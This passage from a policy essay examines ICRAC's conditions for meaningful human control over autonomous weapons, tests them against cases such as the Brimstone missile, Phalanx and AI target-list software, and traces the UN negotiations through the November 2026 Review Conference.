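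An operator who does not understand the machine can do none of this. The two authors therefore wanted operators trained in the weapon's limits, and weapons designed to present information in terms people can understand and to explain why they recommend an attack. They admitted that deep neural networks mostly could not provide such explanations, and concluded that weapons that could not explain their recommendations were incompatible with meaningful control. Taken literally, this would exclude much of modern target recognition, no matter how closely a person supervised it.

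They did not think that one level of control could suit every weapon. The Dutch approach seemed to them too permissive, especially near civilians, and a uniform strict rule would ban missile defences whose legality nobody had disputed. They proposed "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control. Their answers differ from Sharkey's in the middle of the scale:

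| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Person deliberates first | Ideal | Default |
| 2. Person chooses from a list | Acceptable with real deliberation | Default |
| 3. Person approves | Unacceptable | Possible for targets chosen during planning, or where there are no civilians |
| 4. Person can veto | Unacceptable | Possible for purely defensive weapons |
| 5. Machine acts alone | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

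Loitering, learning and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so each counts towards levels 1 and 2. States would also have to agree on every exception together, so no state could exempt its own weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) kept this requirement in a later version of the model, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

The distinctions can be fine, as with the British Brimstone missile. If an officer fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the two authors hold that the officer has chosen the targets, and they count this as level 1. If the officer instead marks out a "kill box" and Brimstone searches it for targets, they hold that the missile has chosen. An early Brimstone that worked only autonomously did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air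 Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

### A drone, a ship and a list of targets

Suppose a commander sends a loitering drone to search an area for two hours and attack any radar it finds. This would not meet the first condition, which requires awareness at the time of each attack. Even if the commander studied the area carefully before launch, a bus may since have parked beside the radar. It would not meet the second condition either, because nobody considers the target. A radio link might satisfy the third, though an operator who does not know that an attack is about to begin has no reason to use it. ICRAC would want the drone to show the operator what it has found and wait for a decision.

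A recent case was worse, because the operators had no control once the drones were on their way. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that on 6 July 2026, Russian drones guided by artificial intelligence attacked fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. One miscalculated its flight path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Human approval of the target might not have prevented the navigation error, but an operator watching the scene could have called off the attack when people came into view.

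A ship's missile defence is a harder case for ICRAC. The US Phalanx gun detects an incoming missile and fires at it within seconds. Its crew can watch the surrounding sea and sky and switch the gun off, so the system could largely satisfy the first and third conditions. It cannot satisfy the second, because no one has time to deliberate about each missile. The conditions therefore seem to outlaw a defence that navies have long used and few people object to.

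ICRAC replies in Working Paper 4, which allows level 4 for weapons that only defend occupied sites or vehicles against incoming shells and missiles. The Berlin statement had already made an exception for customary defences. Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded that some of these defences may act too fast for a person to follow. They suggested displays that help the operator notice unusual objects, for example by using colours to show how closely an object resembles a known projectile.

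This answers the objection only by dropping the second condition for a whole class of weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with Sharkey's evidence, because Patriot is a defensive system too. An exception would have to distinguish a gun firing at missiles over open water from a battery whose radar covers airspace where friendly pilots are flying.

In May 2025, Asaro told a meeting at the UN General Assembly that regulated weapons could target military vehicles and installations autonomously under the Red Cross's two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. ICRAC (2025) insisted that people must be able to supervise these weapons safely, and opposed any automated targeting of people or civilian objects. This position is hard to reconcile with a demand for deliberation before every attack, because it would let a weapon select which tank to destroy in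 an offensive, which Working Paper 4 did not allow.

The three conditions also apply to software that lists targets for staff to approve, though it is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition because a person orders each attack. If the software proposes 200 targets in an eight-hour shift and two officers check them, they have less than five minutes for each. In that time an officer might confirm that a building exists, but could hardly establish who is inside and what their deaths would achieve. The first two conditions therefore fail, but the third is met because the officers can still cancel a strike.

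Checking matters because the lists contain mistakes. In simulated trials by the testing company Vals AI, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). The school's safety would then depend on the officer who has five minutes to check. Staff could keep up if the software proposed fewer targets, but armed forces want it for its speed. In an April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, ICRAC (2025) called the argument for speed circular, because each side needs to go faster only to stay ahead of the other.

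### Schwarz and Suchman on human judgement

Schwarz's account suggests that more time and more staff might not be enough. In a 2018 post for the Red Cross's blog, published the day ICRAC posted her August statement, she doubted that control of such systems could be truly meaningful. Her reasons were that people reason badly when they work through computer interfaces, that they cannot examine the basis of an algorithm's recommendation, and that the machine acts too fast for them to reflect.

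Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, later developed this into a criticism of the idea that weapons are neutral tools. Unlike a rifle, which has little effect on its user's reasoning, a targeting system controls what the operator sees, in what order and for how long, and so affects what seems reasonable to do. One of her examples was ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. The army stressed that a person would still pull the trigger, but Schwarz thought the moral difficulty lay in the earlier selection of targets.

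Experiments such as Cummings's support the claim about cognitive limits. The claim that years of working with these systems weaken an operator's moral judgement is harder to test. If Schwarz is right, the three conditions may be impossible to meet with AI-supported weapons, and ICRAC's standard would in effect ban more systems than ICRAC names in its statements.

Suchman is more concerned with who is put on the target list. Her *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) pointed to mounting evidence against claims of precision in the US counterterrorism programme, which relied on aerial surveillance to choose people to kill. A missile can hit the person it was aimed at even if that person was never a fighter. Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War* summarises her argument that automation compounds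 the problem because the criteria for a "threat" were already unreliable and often drew on ethnic stereotypes and behavioural profiles. Giving an officer more time to check the list would not correct those criteria.

In a separate essay, Suchman wrote that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations. That seems too strong, since better analysis might also clear people whom soldiers wrongly suspect. Her evidence is most persuasive where fighters wear no uniform, and is less relevant to attacks on ships or tanks.

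Both criticisms bear on a dispute that began in February 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, whose Claude models the department was using on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted four leading AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Officials argued that military operations involve too many grey areas for such categorical limits, and that a supplier should not overrule a lawful decision. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, and the department designated it a "supply-chain risk", which barred military contractors from doing business with it.

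Schwarz and four other academics, including the lawyer Jessica Dorsey, wrote about the dispute in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), though not on ICRAC's behalf. They acknowledged that Anthropic's limits went further than its competitors' but called them "quite minimal", since they might still permit AI targeting systems that leave the final order to a person. In *When AI meets the military* (2026), Schwarz and Renic made the same complaint about uses that speed up or expand violence and leave little room for restraint.

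The group's second article, *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026), criticised Anthropic's reasoning. The company had objected mainly that current models were not reliable enough, which implies that better ones might be acceptable. Dorsey, Schwarz and their colleagues replied that people's moral agency tends to diminish when they work in settings where AI has the authority, and that language models should probably be kept well away from targeting decisions. They also cited the models' errors, but that argument will weaken as the models improve. The point about moral agency may become stronger, because people have less reason to question a system that is usually right. The group also did not want Anthropic to set the rules. They wanted binding international rules, because a government that judges the legality of its own attacks has an interest in finding them legal.

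### Judgement, control or both

In August 2019 Asaro complained that a draft report by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts did not mention human control. Under the rolling text that ICRAC welcomed in May 2025, states were to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including a human assessment of legal duties and ethical considerations.

This is still weaker than the three conditions because it does not expressly require anyone to deliberate about each attack, and a state might argue that an assessment before launch was appropriate in its context. It is closer to Working Paper 4, in which Amoroso and Tamburrini also vary control with the circumstances. But they set a high default and let states depart from it only by agreement, whereas "context-appropriate" could let each state judge for itself how much control is needed.

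In March 2026 the United States preferred even weaker wording. Its 2012 directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not explicitly require control. A commander can exercise judgement once, by deciding to launch a weapon into an area, while control suggests being able to change what happens next. ICRAC had listed "appropriate" human judgement among the terms it found too crude. Both sides agree that no fixed level of judgement suits every context. The United States argued this in 2018, and Working Paper 4 cites the argument with approval. They disagree over whether there should be a common minimum and who should set it.

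There is a respectable case for the looser wording. Estonia (2019) held that human control is a practical means of complying with the law and that no separate legal rule requires it. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the Red Cross's blog, went further and argued that attackers may sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon. If control is only a means, a weapon that reliably operated within the law would need less of it. ICRAC can accept that reasoning for the fail-safe function, but not for moral agency. In May 2025, Asaro restated his objection, telling states that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

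## What ICRAC has asked of states at the United Nations, and what they did

In 2009, ICRAC's founders first asked states to start discussing arms control for military robots, with a prohibition on armed autonomous systems as one topic. States began that discussion in 2014 and have continued it since. ICRAC next asked for a treaty, but states have not agreed to one.

### Geneva, 2014 and 2015

Eighty-seven countries took part in the first CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons, which lasted four days in May 2014. ICRAC made statements every day, Sharkey debated Arkin before the delegates, and Asaro spoke on the morality of keeping the decision to kill under human control. Afterwards Sharkey announced that ICRAC had fulfilled the first part of its mission statement.

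Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain stressed meaningful human control, while the United States spoke of "appropriate" human involvement. By Sharkey's account, no country vigorously defended the weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their desirability. None of the 24 countries that discussed the next steps objected to continuing the talks, but a government that wanted no treaty could also agree to that. ICRAC then strengthened its demand, calling for a binding instrument against the research, development and production of fully autonomous weapons.

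Several delegations had also mentioned the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law. It protects people in cases no treaty covers, under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Campaigners could argue that if the public abhors killer robots, the clause already counts against these weapons. This made opinion polls part of the legal argument, and in April 2015 Asaro disputed a survey by the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

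Earlier polling had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, but Horowitz objected that pollsters had asked about the weapons in the abstract. In his own survey experiments, which varied the circumstances, support rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and when using them would protect American troops. He concluded that opposition depended on context and that nobody should make confident claims about the public conscience. Asaro, writing on the clause, distinguishes conscience from opinion. He takes conscience to be a moral judgement that a society reaches through debate and reflection, which a poll can't capture.

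Horowitz's respondents had to accept the disputed premise that the weapons would work as described. But if Asaro's distinction means that polls cannot refute a claim about the public conscience, they cannot support one either, and campaigners have often cited polls that supported their position. Horowitz's results are also a problem for Sparrow's argument from respect, which relies on public hostility to these weapons.

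### A treaty or a "normative framework"

In August 2019, when the Group of Governmental Experts had been meeting for two years, its chair circulated a draft report that set a "normative framework" as the goal. Speaking for ICRAC, Asaro objected that such a framework had no stated legal status. He wanted the group to name a legally binding instrument as its aim and start discussing its contents. He reminded the chair that the group's "guiding principles" were meant to guide its discussions, not to be their result. He also wanted the text to include human control, and offered ICRAC's Working Paper 4 as a source of concepts for a treaty.

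States did more or less the opposite. That November, CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles and told the group to work on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that remained in its mandate for 2024 to 2026. The ambiguity Asaro complained of was useful to diplomats because governments could accept the phrase whether or not they wanted a treaty. It kept Russia and the United States in the talks but postponed the main disagreement for seven years.

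### New York, May 2025

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which includes every UN member and can decide by majority vote. The Assembly held informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. ICRAC member Matthew Breay Bolton of Pace University asked delegates to consider human security and the natural environment as well as strategic stability. Asaro delivered two longer statements, one technical and one ethical.

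In the technical statement, Asaro argued that nobody yet has the tools to verify and validate AI weapons, "if they are possible at all". This is too strong if taken literally, because an army can estimate an error rate from thousands of trials. But the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to change those conditions. Suppose a weapon has learned to recognise a certain tank, and the crews start covering their tanks with nets and metal cages. The army needs new pictures, which are hard to collect in contested territory, and then has to retrain the system. Asaro pointed out that each substantial update may break something that worked before, so the testing has to start again.

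He also warned about generative AI, which he expected to be used in these weapons. Such systems produce false output that is hard to tell from accurate output. He said their architecture makes this inevitable, so engineers can manage the errors but not eliminate them. People make errors too, so a commander would want to know whether people or these systems make fewer, and whether anyone would catch the errors in time.

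Asaro largely followed Altmann on escalation, but added that leaders who do not understand their own weapons may overestimate them and attack first. His last technical point, similar to Suchman's argument about precision, was that accuracy alone is little help to a commander in judging whether an attack is discriminate or proportionate.

These are good reasons for caution, but most concern the current state of the technology, so a government could answer them with stricter testing instead of a ban. Asaro's ethical statement does not have this weakness.

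There he argued that proportionality is a judgement about values, such as what a bridge is worth to a community or a hill to a campaign, and that such values are not "intrinsically numerical". A programmer who assigns them numbers does so arbitrarily. Training an algorithm to learn them from data is worse, because then no person has set them. Armed forces already estimate civilian deaths in numbers, but estimating that an attack will kill four people is different from deciding how much military advantage would justify those deaths. An officer could make that decision in advance and have the machine apply it, but Asaro would object that the officer had judged the case before it happened.

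Asaro called this "pre-authorizing" when the targets are people. To attack people automatically, a weapon needs a digital profile of a person, and whoever approves the profile has approved the deaths of everyone who fits it. He conceded that infantry might legally be as much a military target as a tank, but saw a moral difference. The purpose of fighting, in his view, is to remove the enemy's ability to use force. Someone who attacks a tank accepts that the crew may die, whereas a machine built to attack people is meant to kill them. He thought that automating such attacks would harm everyone's dignity, and that accepting them on the battlefield would make them easier to accept elsewhere.

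The difference is smaller than he suggested. An engineer could build a weapon that recognises and attacks rifles, and the death of whoever is holding one would then also be a side effect. An algorithm that chooses which tank to hit still kills the crew, so his distinction is hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same statement, that any life an algorithm decides to take is taken arbitrarily. Perhaps the best defence of the distinction is the practical one that a tank is nearly always a military object, whereas a person's status can change in a moment, through surrender or injury.

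### The two-tier approach

Asaro placed this argument within the two-tier approach, which the Red Cross had put forward in 2021. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. The second tier would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, under human supervision, and within limits on area, duration and scale.

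ICRAC accepted this for military vehicles and installations but not for civilian objects, even when an enemy is using them and a soldier could lawfully attack them. If troops set up a machine gun in a farmhouse, the house may become a lawful target, but a person would have to order the attack on it.

In 2009 the founders had asked states to consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, and in 2012 Asaro would discuss exemptions only for borderline cases such as anti-missile defences. By 2025 ICRAC was prepared to accept a regulated autonomous drone that hunts tanks. This was a considerable concession, though Asaro may have been working within the proposal most likely to win support. ICRAC's position also depends heavily on the Red Cross's limits, because if machines cannot judge proportionality, they can only be trusted to attack tanks where no civilians are at risk.

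### The rolling text

While ICRAC spoke in New York, the Group of Governmental Experts was working on a draft in Geneva. CCW members had instructed it in 2023 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text", which he introduced during the second session of 2024. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

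The draft gave supporters of a treaty a specific text to support. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations, according to *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. By August 2026 the group had grown to more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument.

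The text never included the prohibition ICRAC wanted most, a ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch called for this ban in January 2026 in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), and complained that the prohibitions already in the text largely repeated current law. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that other observers made the same request that month. Some also objected to a paragraph that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures. The paragraph, which In den Bosch had taken from the treaty banning cluster munitions, left out that treaty's requirement that states report what they keep.

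The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is fairly robust. In den Bosch explained in a transcribed UN session before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. A weapon that only attacks a particular formation picked out by an officer falls outside the definition, while one that finds targets of a type the officer specified falls inside it. Amoroso and Tamburrini had made almost the same distinction for the Brimstone missile in 2019.

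The result was weaker on human control. The draft that ICRAC praised in May 2025 required a person to assess both legal obligations and "ethical considerations". The chair separated the two in January, and in his September summary of the final version he described control and human judgement only as ways of ensuring compliance with the law. Turkey stated for the record that this wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant control over a weapon. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but it still wanted to negotiate on what remained.

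### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended with its report, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, split into three sessions and ending with a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. By the middle of the conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

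Consensus gave the others a veto. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the talks ran through Friday night. Magnus Løvold, of the pro-treaty group Lex International, followed the wording in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
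| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The conference therefore adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states have until 2028 to do it. The word "elaborate" may matter less than the fight over it suggests, since the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states ended up with a binding treaty. The greater loss was that the mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, so any state that opposes a protocol can block it again. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome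 a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The Americans had, however, suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. The same summary lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had joined the Irish call a month earlier, so either they changed their position or one of the summaries is wrong.

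ICRAC seems to have played little public part in any of this. In August 2026 the newest items on its front page were still the statements of May 2025, though its members may well have spoken in Geneva without the committee publishing anything. Schwarz, one of its vice-chairs, called the outcome a "damp squib" that put the viability of the negotiating framework in question, but Løvold identified her only by her university post.

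A majority could still bypass the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol, and if most members agree, the Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots put the threshold at 65 members, and 66 were already willing to negotiate on the rolling text. But some of them may be less willing to negotiate without Russia and the United States.

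### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, ThePrint reported in March 2026. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for extra restrictions. He said the weapons might help armed forces comply with the law. He agreed that human control was important but said each state should decide how to exercise it. The United States also prefers national controls.

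This view has merits beyond self-interest. Distinction and proportionality apply to every type of weapon, and a commander who releases a weapon he cannot direct at a military target is already breaking the law. A special treaty could quickly become outdated or ban a weapon that would have spared civilians. If the leading military powers do not join, it will mainly bind states that have no such weapons.

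ICRAC answered in May 2025 that, without clear binding limits, nothing safeguards against the indiscriminate use of weapons built for speed and scale, whether deliberate or because people have stopped exercising judgement. This understates what the law already forbids. A better argument starts from Russia's position that each state decides what human control means. Two armies can then use the same weapon in the same way and reach opposite conclusions about whether anyone was in control. Austria warned in September of a "myriad of national approaches". A treaty could set a common minimum for human control, which the general duties in existing law do not.

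ICRAC also wants to protect soldiers from automated attack, but existing law lets armies target enemy combatants directly, so nobody can derive a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons from it. If Asaro is right about dignity, the law has to change. The Red Cross supports this ban too, and renewed its call in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), two weeks after the conference.

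### What can be traced to ICRAC

ICRAC's influence is easiest to see at the start of the international discussions. It called for them nearly five years before states held the first, and two of its founders addressed that meeting. Its ideas also reached the UN through Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In 2013 Heyns urged states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots, reportedly drawing on Asaro's work. That is plausible, since Asaro's central claim was that killing without human judgement is arbitrary. Asaro quoted Heyns's line that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" at the end of his ethical statement in 2025.

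Nobody can say whether the CCW would have taken up the subject without ICRAC, because there were other causes. Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity*, the Pentagon had issued its directive and the campaign had launched, all within about six months of Heyns's report.

Others contributed more than ICRAC to later developments. Article 36 supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", the Red Cross proposed the two-tier approach, and in den Bosch assembled the rolling text from states' proposals. Brazil and Ireland organised the groups of states that wanted to negotiate. When in den Bosch presented the finished text, he named the Red Cross among those who had helped and thanked civil society and academia collectively. Parts of the text resemble the earlier Working Paper 4, but this doesn't show that the drafters used it.
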